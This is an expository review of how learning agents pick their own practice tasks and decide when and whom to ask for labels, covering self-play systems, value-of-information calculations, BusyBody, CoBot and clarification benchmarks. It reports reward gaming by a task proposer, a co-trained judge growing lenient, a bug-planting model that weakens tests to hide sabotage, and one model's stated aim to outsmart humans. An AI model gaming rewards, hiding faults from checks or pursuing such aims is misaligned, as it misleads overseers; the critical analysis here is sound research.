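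After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups of goals to reach 90% success in every category of achievable goal. Its predictions of success on goals it had never practised were off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. A version with expert-defined groups learned even faster, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group that the agent could quickly discard.

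The agent chose among goals it was given, and the game determined whether it had succeeded. Its language model had 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending the findings to real-world learning.

### Language models that write their own tasks

Language models can write tasks as well as choose them. In the usual design, a proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it and a checker scores the attempt. One model can be both proposer and solver, with different instructions for each role. Researchers call this self-play, after the game programs that improved by playing against themselves.

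*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this design. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then practises by working out one of the three from the others: the output from the program and input, an input that would produce the output, or the program from example inputs and outputs. The computer checks each answer by running code.

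The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75. If all eight succeed, or none do, it gets zero. The formula gives the highest rewards for tasks the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. It also measures difficulty rather than progress, so the random-digit task, with its 10% success rate, would get 0.9. A separate filter keeps such tasks out by running every proposed program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ.

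The average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points even though the training used only code. But learning to choose tasks contributed less than the 10.2-point overall gain suggests. In a related model, training only the solver gave a score 1.4 points lower than training both the solver and the task proposer.

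Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, think a system like this will run out of things to learn. They argue that a person locked up with a Python interpreter could master the language but would never discover what real software contains. Their model works in real code repositories. In one role it plants a bug and weakens the tests so they no longer reveal it. In the other it gets the missing tests as a specification and has to repair the code. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes tests fail and that every altered file contributes to the bug. The model's failed repairs become new, messier bugs to fix.

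The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests built from real software problems. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. Because the two versions used the same settings and software environments, this comparison is stronger evidence for self-written tasks than *Absolute Zero* offers.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run. It started with 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one. A third role, the Guide, scored how relevant and cleanly stated the new problem was, and the proposer's reward was the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score.

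Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same statements left 1,346 of them unproved. The self-play system proved almost 10% of those. After 200 rounds, its 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the full set than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts per statement. This comparison favors the small model, which had made 6.3 million attempts by then, while the large one made about 13,000. The extra problems it proved were still real gains, and Lean had checked all the proofs.

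### Practice when no machine can check the answer

Python, software tests and Lean produce the labels in these systems, so the agent never has to ask anyone. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) likewise relies on a formal verifier, though it starts from problem specifications that its designers supply. The invented office agent could practise adding up invoices or matching totals to purchase orders this way, but not assigning cost categories, because no program can compute which category the company wants for carbon credits.

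One substitute is a majority vote, in which the solver answers several times and the most common answer becomes the label. The R-Zero system uses this method, and several later ones copied it. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains a model on questions about video, compares such votes with answers obtained by running code. Voting would have mislabeled 52.5% of 7,420 questions. In 14.8% of cases, all eight attempts agreed on the same wrong option, so requiring a unanimous vote would not have caught those errors.

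*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model loses by learning from its own judgements instead of the true answers. The models solved logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters improved its score from 31.0% to at most 44.8% using its own judgements, compared with 53.3% using the true answers. A model three times the size almost closed the gap when it repeatedly criticised and revised its answers, scoring 52.8% compared with 53.6% using the true answers.

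A trained judge can also stand in for a checker on open-ended work such as writing or advice. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed judge stops being useful once it can no longer tell the solver's better answers from its worse ones. *J-Zero* therefore trains the judge too, on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. Similarly, an answer assembled from easier sub-questions should be better than one written in a single attempt.

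The paper's 4-billion-parameter model improved for ten rounds, from 9.6 to 20.8 on tests of open-ended work, while two rival methods peaked after two rounds. With a fixed judge, it reached only 16.4. The labels were far from reliable. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the pairs independently, the assembled answer won only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth. The "zero data" in the paper's title also needs qualifying, because the judge started as a reward model already trained to score answers.

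All five systems still depended on choices that people made in advance:

| System | Who writes the tasks | What checks the answers | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGELLAN (Gaven and colleagues) | People | The game | The game and the list of goals |
| Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues) | The model | Python | Three kinds of task, banned software packages, no randomness |
| Self-play SWE-RL (Wei and colleagues) | The model | Software tests | The repositories, the kinds of bug, their minimum size |
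| Self-Guided Self-Play (Bailey and colleagues) | The model | Lean | The target statements and the Guide's scoring rules |
| J-Zero (Chu and colleagues) | The model | A trained judge | The starting judge and the rules for which answer is better |

### How self-chosen practice goes wrong

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a task a model writes for itself must be valid, learnable by that model, and useful, meaning that it exercises an ability the model will need later. Checkers address validity, and difficulty rewards address learnability. Usefulness is much harder to score, which leads to many of the failures.

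The simplest failure is a task that is too easy to teach anything. When Wei and colleagues just asked their model to plant bugs, it made superficial one-line changes. They got better practice tasks by telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the software. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that self-play methods often improve quickly and then collapse within a few rounds, because the proposer drifts towards trivial or impossible tasks.

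Difficult tasks can be useless too. In one of Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the proposer wrote problems without seeing the unproved statements. Many of these problems were hard for the solver, but they brought no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning.

In another experiment the proposer saw the target statements but had no Guide, and it learned to earn its reward with convoluted problems. More than 80% of them ended in chains of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver got more solvable problems to train on but proved fewer of the targets. The Guide stopped this, though it improved the final result only modestly, raising the projected limit from 65.5% of targets to 67.1%. The Guide's rules came from people who had read generated problems during a long trial run and noted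 the flaws they saw.

A judge that trains alongside the solver can create a similar illusion. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* points out that a judge that simply grows more favourable to the solver hides the weaknesses it should expose. Because the scores rise, nobody has a reason to look for those weaknesses.

Practice tasks can also become less varied. A model that writes tasks from its own knowledge tends to reuse concepts it already has, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites an extreme case in which models left to talk to themselves end up in the same few states whatever the starting topic. Designers have tried several remedies. J-Zero penalises near-duplicate tasks, and a system called SPICE writes its questions from outside documents. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a system that records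 the causes of recurring errors and writes new questions about them, while *Skill Self-Play* (2026) steers the proposer with a library of skills that it revises during training. Outside documents seem the most promising of these for an office, since they can contain information the model lacks.

Finally, an agent may acquire abilities that nobody wanted it to have. Wei and colleagues' method trains the same weights to repair bugs and to plant them where the tests won't find them, so a company that wanted a repair agent would get one that is also well practised at sabotage. Limiting the topics an agent practises may not limit what it learns, since the large gain in mathematics from practice on code shows that training can affect abilities well beyond the chosen tasks.

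One of Zhao and colleagues' models occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A stray sentence like this is weak evidence that the model had such a goal, but Zhao and colleagues still concluded that such systems need oversight even when they learn without human-written tasks.

### Should people choose the goals?

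Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent that decided entirely for itself what to do would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose teachable autotelic agents, which choose their own goals but let people influence the choice. The proposal is modeled on guided play, in which a child explores freely and an adult steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. Education researchers consider this more effective than strict instruction or leaving the child alone. The child explores first, so that it has interests for the adult to build on. The adult then sets tasks slightly beyond what the child can do unaided.

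A person would steer what an artificial agent learns by changing how it represents goals or which goals it tends to pick. In 2021 this was mostly a plan. None of the three autotelic systems that Sigaud and colleagues examined could recognise when someone was trying to teach it, or learn by watching others. Later experiments support the general idea. Agents learned faster in the game used to test MAGELLAN when experts had grouped the goals, and self-play in Lean worked only when people supplied the targets.

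Zhao and colleagues doubt that people can keep producing enough good problems, and they expect human-written tasks to teach very little to a system that has surpassed human ability. Wei and colleagues add that human-written material is often unreliable unless someone checks it carefully, and their bug-planting model learned more than the version that used human-written material. Gaven and colleagues call expert groupings of tasks brittle because they rely on the assumption that practice in one group doesn't help with another.

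These objections are convincing about individual exercises but much weaker about goals. People chose the overall goal in every one of these experiments, so none of them shows that a model would choose a better one. In Bailey and colleagues' arrangement, people pick the goal and the model works out the intermediate steps, which is also the most sensible division for a workplace agent. In the invented office, the purchasing manager could ask for fewer misfiled software invoices and let the agent pick its own practice cases from the audited files. Those files contain no answer for carbon-removal credits, so the agent would have to ask someone about them.

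## Deciding whether to ask, and whom

A question is worth asking if the agent expects the answer to improve its work enough to outweigh the burden of asking. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from knowing something before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. For an agent that learns, the gain includes the benefit in every later case that the answer helps it get right.

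### What an answer is worth

Suppose the invented office agent could ask the accounts clerk where carbon-removal credits belong. A correct answer would prevent mistakes on 2% of the next 500 invoices, and each mistake costs $4 to fix:

gain = 0.02 × 500 × $4 = $40

The clerk replies to 60% of the agent's questions, and 90% of the replies are right. Each question also uses up $3 of the clerk's time, even if the clerk reads it and never replies. The net value of asking is then

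0.6 × 0.9 × $40 − $3 = $18.60

so the agent should ask. If the company expected hardly any more invoices of this kind and the gain fell to $2, the net value would be 0.6 × 0.9 × $2 − $3 = −$1.92, and the agent should make its best guess. With this clerk, the gain has to exceed about $5.56 before a question pays.

So far the calculation treats a wrong answer as harmless. In practice a wrong label can be worse than no label, because the agent will apply it with confidence to every similar invoice. Write a for the chance of a reply, q for the chance that a reply is right, G for the gain from a right answer, H for the harm from a wrong one and c for the cost of asking:

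net value = a × [q × G − (1 − q) × H] − c

If a wrong label does $40 of harm, the net value drops from $18.60 to $16.20. The agent should still ask this clerk unless the harm exceeds $310. If a source is right only half the time, the two terms in the brackets cancel out, so even a free question is worth nothing.

An answer also has no immediate value if the agent would do the same thing whatever it heard. Tang and colleagues created planning tasks with facts missing from the records, and used an optimisation program to work out what each missing fact was worth. In one task, the agent has to choose a recipe for a sweet factory. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. Learning the true price of maltose does change it, so the agent should ask about maltose.

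Their measure is called regret. It is the loss that even the safest plan x risks while the agent doesn't know whether a fact holds:

regret = min over x of max { loss of x if the fact holds, loss of x if it does not }

Regret is based on the worst case, so it needs no probabilities, unlike the invoice calculation. It also shows that the value of one answer depends on the others. In a ride-scheduling task, a rule that one vehicle must be back by 10:00 had a regret of 0.353 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for an agent that knew only the records, but 0.007 for an agent that knew all the other missing facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, regret was 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. An agent therefore can't score its questions once and then ask them in that order.

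### BusyBody: learning when to interrupt by interrupting

In *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* (2007), Microsoft researchers Kapoor and Horvitz applied this reasoning to a learning program called BusyBody. It predicts how disruptive it would be to interrupt a computer user at a given moment, so that other software can deliver an alert or hold it back. It tracks typing, window switching, calendar entries and the sound of conversation. To get labels, it opens a small window and asks whether the user is busy, which is itself an interruption.

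BusyBody decides whether to ask by computing the value of probing:

VOP = k × (V_new − V_now) − C

V_now is the value the system expects to deliver per alert with its present model, and V_new is the value it expects to deliver per alert after learning the answer. k is the number of future alerts to count, and C is the cost of the interruption. The system asks whenever the result is zero or more.

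V_new depends on an answer the program doesn't have yet. BusyBody therefore retrains its model twice, once as though the user had said "busy" and once as though the user had said "not busy". It then averages the two results, weighted by the probability the current model assigns to each answer. It estimates C in the same way, since a question is more disruptive when the user is busy. A large k makes the program ask a lot in its first days, when each answer can be useful for the longest time. If the model is confidently wrong about the user, the program will also misestimate how much an answer would improve the model.

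Kapoor and Horvitz first replayed two weeks of recorded data from two colleagues. For a program manager, the value-based rule asked 6 questions and predicted 68% of the test cases correctly. A rule that asked whenever the model was uncertain reached 67% with 88 questions, and asking at random reached 59% with 169. After the researchers subtracted the burden of answering the questions, only value-based asking left the user better off. Results for the second colleague, a developer, looked even better (92% after 3 questions), but the percentages suggest that the test set had only about 26 cases.

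In *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) then tested four strategies in a field study. Each of 37 Microsoft employees ran one version of BusyBody for two weeks. One version combined the value of information with forgetting. It set aside old answers that no longer fitted the user's current situation and brought them back if they became relevant again.

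| When BusyBody asked | Questions per day | Users who were busy when asked | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random times | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| When uncertain | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| When the answer was worth it | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| When worth it, with forgetting | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

The version with forgetting asked roughly 36 questions per person in the first week and almost none in the second. It was the only version that asked significantly fewer questions than the random one, so the study supports combining value of information with forgetting more strongly than using value of information alone.

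People whom BusyBody interrupted at random said they were busy 73% of the time, so always guessing "busy" would probably have been more accurate than the model built from their answers. The annoyance scores are hard to interpret because every version asked two extra questions an hour to collect test data, and users couldn't tell those from the other questions.

After the study, 24 of 36 respondents said the system would be better if it asked questions only during a short training period, which is a problem for any agent meant to keep learning. Users of the version with forgetting split five to five, which suggests that people may tolerate indefinite questions if they are rare.

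### Whom to ask

BusyBody has one user, so it can ask only one person. The CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University travel around an office building full of possible helpers. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes an early version that escorts visitors to their meetings and can ask them for its own location. The robot can decide to ask either when its estimates of its position are too spread out or when the most likely positions call for different moves. The second trigger avoids questions that wouldn't change the robot's route.

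CoBot has no arms, so it also needs somebody to press the lift buttons. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, worked out which office it should go to if nobody is at the lift. This is physical help, but the same terms apply to labels:

| Term | For the robot | For a label in the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Chance that the person is in the office | Chance that the clerk is at work |
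| Interruptibility | Chance that the person isn't busy | Lower while the clerk closes the month's accounts |
| Expertise | Chance that the help succeeds | Chance that the answer is right |
| Recency | Time since the person last helped | Time since the clerk's last answer |
| Frequency | How often the person helps each week | How many questions the clerk answers each week |
| Willingness | Chance of agreeing, given interruptibility, recency and frequency | Chance of a reply |

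CoBot adds up penalties for travelling to the office and back, for failure, and for making a helper feel unnecessary. If somebody refuses, it has to choose another office, so a full calculation would cover every possible sequence of refusals. That is too much to compute for a whole building, so CoBot picks the best next office each time.

Rosenthal and Veloso based these terms on an online survey of 50 people. Respondents' expectations of helping again depended significantly on whether they were in a meeting and how recently and how often they had helped. Most wanted the robot to look for somebody at the lift before it disturbed anyone in an office. They also disliked wasted effort. If they walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% said they would help again within eight hours, but only 47% said so if somebody who could have helped had turned up in the meantime. These answers were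 about imagined situations, and people may act differently when a robot actually appears at the door.

In CoBot's first trials, the robot found help at the lift after one minute on average over 66 trips between floors. People used the lift only every five to ten minutes, but curious people were following the robot around. The novelty had worn off by the time the researchers tested the version that goes looking for helpers, and that version waited 190 seconds on average before leaving the lift. A company that tries out an office agent for two weeks could overestimate the reply rate for the same reason.

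The robot can see at once whether the lift doors have opened, but a wrong label, such as an incorrect cost category, might go unnoticed until the audit. Expertise therefore deserves more weight when an agent is choosing a source of labels. The next table compares three sources in the invented office, using made-up figures. A right answer gains $40, and a wrong one either does no harm or costs $40.

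| Source | Replies | Right when it replies | Cost of asking | Net value, no harm | Net value, $40 harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | 60% | 90% | $3 | $18.60 | $16.20 |
| Purchasing manager | 40% | 95% | $8 | $7.20 | $6.40 |
| Supplier-register agent | 100% | 55% | $0 | $22.00 | $4.00 |

An agent that ignored the harm would put every question to the supplier-register agent, which is instant and free but wrong almost half the time. Counting the harm makes the clerk the best choice. If the clerk doesn't reply, the agent can then ask the purchasing manager, which raises the expected value to $16.20 + 0.4 × $6.40 = $18.76. Asking the manager first and the clerk second gives $16.12.

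Research on active learning mostly left out the choice of whom to ask. In *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) point out that traditional methods assume a single source that is always available, is always right and charges the same for every label. Pinar Donmez and Jaime Carbonell's proactive learning (2008) dropped the assumption of one perfect, free and always willing source, and has the learner choose a question and a source together.

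Herde and colleagues define the general problem as deciding who answers which question, and when, so as to minimise

cost of later mistakes + cost of labels

usually within a fixed budget. Their example is a project in which engineers judge how much solar power a local electricity grid can take. The engineers disagree with one another, some are too busy, some find a grid too hard to judge, and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will take. Finding the best schedule beforehand is very difficult, so most methods choose the best next question and source, see what comes back and choose again.

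All of these calculations need figures for each source, and a newly installed agent has none. It has to start with guesses and correct them as replies come in. But an agent that keeps a record of how its colleagues respond could come to favour the lenient ones.

### Budgets for questions

With a confidence threshold, including one set by conformal prediction, an agent asks whenever it is uncertain enough, regardless of how much depends on the answer. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model compare the expected benefit of each question with the effort it demands of the user. Their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping.

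A later test was less favourable. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for customer-service tasks and compared it with a plain limit on the number of questions. Eight language models served simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question used up one unit of the customer's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the customer had already given the answer.

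Limiting the models to one, two or three questions reduced the attention cost by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. The models kept 86% to 94% of the task score they had reached with unlimited questions. These percentages make the limits look better than they are, because much of the score came without asking anything. The models kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the part that came from asking.

The value-of-information method didn't reduce the attention cost. In a follow-up with three GPT models and the same limit on questions, the models also chose less valuable questions with the method than without it. A likely reason is that the method depends on a language model's own estimates of what it would learn, which can be poor. BusyBody could measure its expected improvement by retraining a small model, but retraining a large one for this is impractical. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the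 attention cost by only 16%. For now, a fixed limit is the most dependable way to control how often an agent asks, though it doesn't improve the questions.

When the agent checked each question against a verbatim record of what the customer had already said, the attention cost fell by another 13%, mostly because the agent dropped questions of little value. The same check without the record made the results slightly worse. The record matters because needless questions are much of what annoys people. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of their judgements. Question length made little difference.

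The right limit on questions depends on the model. On telephone and internet support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues valued a unit of attention at three points of task score, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. The most efficient models should therefore get the larger allowance, even if others seem to need more help.

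### Do current agents ask at the right moments?

An agent can err by asking when it already has what it needs, or by not asking when it doesn't. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured both errors on 500 real software problems in *Ambig-SWE*. They gave coding agents either the full description of a problem or a shortened one without essential details, and let them question a simulated user. The table shows how often agents asked about complete descriptions (needless) and failed to ask about incomplete ones (missed). Under the neutral instruction, agents could ask if anything was unclear, while the strong instruction described questions as critical to success.

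| Model | Neutral: needless | Neutral: missed | Strong: needless | Strong: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about almost everything and DeepSeek about almost nothing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 became less likely both to ask unnecessarily and to fail to ask when necessary. When required to ask about the incomplete descriptions, every model solved significantly more problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full descriptions. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked roughly 50% more questions than Claude Sonnet 4 but had a similar success rate.

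These models are now old, but newer ones still ask too rarely and often ask useless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. On requests for information, where users most often left requirements out, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with the requirements.

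Phone assistants show a similar pattern. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent vague requests such as "order lunch for me today" and a log of the user's past activity. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 44% of these tasks and asked 0.4 questions per task. Two thirds of its failures came from asking too little. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as often and did worse, so the number of questions explains only part of the difference. When there was no request and the agent had to decide whether to offer help, Claude made the opposite mistake, and 60% of its failures were unwanted interventions.

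An agent can find a user's usual restaurant in the user's history, but perhaps not whether a guest is coming today. *iPrefBench* (2026) therefore distinguishes between what an agent can infer from that history and what only the user can supply. An agent should look up the first kind of information and ask the user only for the second.

Asking more questions doesn't help much if the agent can't tell which facts matter. On Tang and colleagues' largest planning tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that affected the best plan.

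One remedy is to separate finding questions from choosing among them. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. In Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume* (2026), the model decides for itself whether to ask, and according to *CONTRA* it often misses necessary questions. With a limit of five questions, the CONTRA method scored higher than the *Ask or Assume* method with all four models tested.

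That comparison used an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of questions that address a real gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the questions cover). Trinh and colleagues use a similar score, Ask-F1, to stop agents from doing well by asking about everything:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks ten questions and covers three of the gaps has a precision of 30%, a recall of 75% and an F1 score of 0.43. An agent that asks one question and covers one gap has a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and an F1 score of 0.40. The scores are nearly equal, although most colleagues would clearly prefer one agent to the other. F1 treats every gap and every question as equally important, so a company still needs its own estimates of how much harm mistakes and interruptions cause.

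Clear rules make it much easier for an agent to decide whether to ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) distinguishes between acting, asking for permission, asking for missing information and refusing. When the rules for choosing among these were explicit, the ten models it tested followed them with balanced accuracy of 97% to 100%. Their errors came when it was unclear how much the user had delegated. The invented company could therefore avoid many bad decisions with a written rule, such as "always ask before using a new cost category", and have the agent estimate the value of a question only where no rule applies.

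Most of these benchmarks use a language model to play the person who answers, and the results depend on how helpful that simulated person is. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, checking questions against the record raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points when simulated customers revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Tang and colleagues compared a simulated colleague with 19 real people. After the agent proposed an unworkable plan, 7% of the simulated colleague's replies left out the fact needed to correct the plan, compared with 43% of the real people's replies.

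## Asking so that people answer

The invented accounts clerk replies to 60% of the office agent's questions. That figure was fixed in the calculations for choosing whom to ask, but it depends partly on the questions. The clerk can answer some immediately but would have to search through old contracts to answer others. An agent can therefore get more labels by changing how it asks, as well as by choosing better people to ask.

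### Eight months of questions on Instagram

*Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment on getting people to answer. The agent asked strangers questions on Instagram by picking newly posted photos and commenting on each one with a question. A program extracted answers from the replies, and these were used as labels to train a vision model to answer questions about pictures.

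The agent had to find questions that would teach the model something and that people would also bother to answer. Its reward was a weighted average of the two aims:

R = α × R_interaction + (1 − α) × R_knowledge

R_knowledge is the vision model's uncertainty about the answer. R_interaction comes from a classifier that predicts whether a question will get an informative reply. The classifier is trained on the agent's own past questions, with those that brought new information counted as successes and the rest as failures. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary active learning.

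The next table shows how the reward works, using made-up scores and α = 0.5.

| Question | R_interaction | R_knowledge | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these tools for left-handed people? | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| What colour is the shirt? | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Is that a deer? | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The agent would ask about the tools if it were rewarded only for knowledge, the shirt if it were rewarded only for replies, and the deer under the mixed reward. Adding the scores is a little crude, because a question that nobody would ever answer can still score 0.5 if the model is uncertain enough. The calculation for the invented office gives such a question a value of zero, because it multiplies the gain by the chance of a reply.

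Krishna and colleagues also had to narrow the agent's choice of sentences. Trial and error over all possible wordings would take hundreds of millions of attempts, and people would stop answering long before that. So the researchers first trained a network on realistic human questions. The agent then only had to choose a point in a compressed space of such questions, and a fixed decoder turned that point into words.

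Over eight months, they compared this "socially situated" agent with three others:

| Agent | Reward | Questions that got an answer | Vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socially situated | Knowledge and replies | Rose from 22% to 33% | 39.44% accuracy |
| Active learning | Knowledge only | Fell to 12.3% | 31.4% accuracy |
| Human preference | Replies only | Highest of the four | No improvement |
| Baseline with free wording | Knowledge, replies and grammar | Fell to 6% | No useful data |

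One sentence in the paper swaps the 12.3% and the 6%, but two later passages make clear which agent had which rate.

The active-learning agent drifted towards long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools suited a left-handed or a right-handed person. It asked 274,893 questions and got about 30,000 answers, while the socially situated agent asked 236,000 and got about 70,000. (The active learner's totals work out at 11% over the whole run, which doesn't quite fit a rate that fell to 12.3%, so these figures are best read as approximate.)

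The human-preference agent settled on a few easy questions, such as the time of day in a photo, and its vision model learned to answer little besides times and colours. Rewarding an agent for getting replies also gives it a reason to please people, which can cause other problems.

The baseline agent could combine words in any way, and many of its questions made no sense. Few people answered them, so the agent had little to learn from and its questions got worse. The researchers shut it down when its response rate fell to 6%. A current language model can write coherent questions without this training, so that failure is mostly of historical interest. The other two failures came from the agents' goals, and a more fluent agent with the same goals could repeat them.

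The socially situated agent's vision model improved about as fast per answer as the active learner's, so choosing questions that people liked didn't noticeably reduce how much the model learned from each answer. The agent did better because it got more than twice as many answers. Its Instagram answers also suited the task better than labels from existing datasets, raising accuracy from 18.13% to 39.44%, while the same number of existing labels raised it only from 11.24% to 17.45%. The test used social media photos, which favours labels from the same place, but an office agent would be in a similar position because it needs to know how its own company files invoices.

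Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, reviewed every question alongside its photo before it was posted and approved only those that seemed neither offensive nor problematic. The response rates therefore apply to an agent with human reviewers. Without them, a few bad questions could have put people off. The reviewing was also a lot of work, because the agent posted 3.4 approved questions for every answer it received, and the active learner posted about nine.

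The reward also counted a question as the same failure whether a person found it intrusive and said nothing or never saw it. Krishna and colleagues describe the agent as learning social norms, but it directly learned only which questions get answers.

### Easier questions

As the experiment went on, the socially situated agent asked more about what things were made of, what colour they were and whether something was in the picture. It asked less often how many things there were, what someone was doing, or why. *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, illustrates the change with a photo of a person and an unfamiliar four-legged animal. The question "What type of animal is that?" might get a sarcastic reply or none. "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get the correction that it's a deer. The guess shows what kind of answer would help, and correcting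 it takes only a few words.

The invented office agent could do the same, rather than ask the clerk how the company treats environmental purchases. It could write: "I have an invoice for carbon-removal credits and would file it under professional services. Is that right, or does it belong somewhere else?" The second half of the question matters because a busy clerk might otherwise accept any guess that isn't obviously absurd.

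Better wording has a limited effect on how often people answer. Krishna and colleagues hired people to edit the agent's questions to attract more replies without changing what they asked. People answered 37% of the edited questions, compared with 33% of the agent's own. Whether the agent identified itself as AI made no statistically detectable difference.

Easy questions can also teach the agent less. The clerk can confirm an invoice's category in a second, while explaining the choice might take five minutes, but the explanation could let the agent categorize a hundred later invoices. An agent that learns from reply rates would tend to stop asking for explanations unless its reward gave enough weight to what it learns from them.

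### When the answer helps the person who gives it

The Instagram users got nothing in return for their answers. Users of CML (Command Matching and Learning), the chatbot that Liu and colleagues present as a working example of SOLA, have a better reason to help, because it asks them for labels when they have just typed a command it doesn't understand.

A developer first writes a few seed commands for each action, with placeholders for the details, such as "switch off the light in X1". CML compares whatever the user types with these phrases. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen", and CML finds no match. It then proceeds as follows:

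1. CML works out which part of the command it understands and which known commands look similar.
2. It tells the user that it didn't understand and offers some likely meanings: switching off the kitchen light, switching it on, or changing the colour of the light.
3. The user picks the first.
4. CML asks about the details of the action, such as which room the user means.
5. It puts a placeholder where "the kitchen" was and stores "turn off the light in X1" as a new seed command for switching off lights.

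From then on, CML recognizes the phrase from any user. If none of the options is right, the user rephrases the command and gets a new list. After a set number of failed attempts, CML stops asking and learns nothing. When it can't make a good guess at what the user meant, it asks for a rephrasing without showing a list, because irrelevant options could make the user lose confidence in it.

In *Building an Application Independent Natural Language Interface*, Mazumder, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested CML on two applications, one where users arranged coloured blocks and one where they designed a web page. The table shows how often the best version chose the right action.

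| Commands | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks (313 commands) | 67.73% | 68.69% |
| Web page (206 commands) | 80.58% | 83.98% |
| Web page, three easily confused actions | 82.92% | 90.24% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. CML got three more commands right with the blocks and seven more with the web page. The percentages in the last row fit a rise from 34 to 37 correct commands out of 41, though they look more impressive. Mazumder and colleagues expect a larger improvement when many users repeat similar commands, which is plausible, since their test commands seldom resembled the newly learned ones. But only five graduate students wrote the commands, and they also judged whether CML had understood them. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much the questions bothered them.

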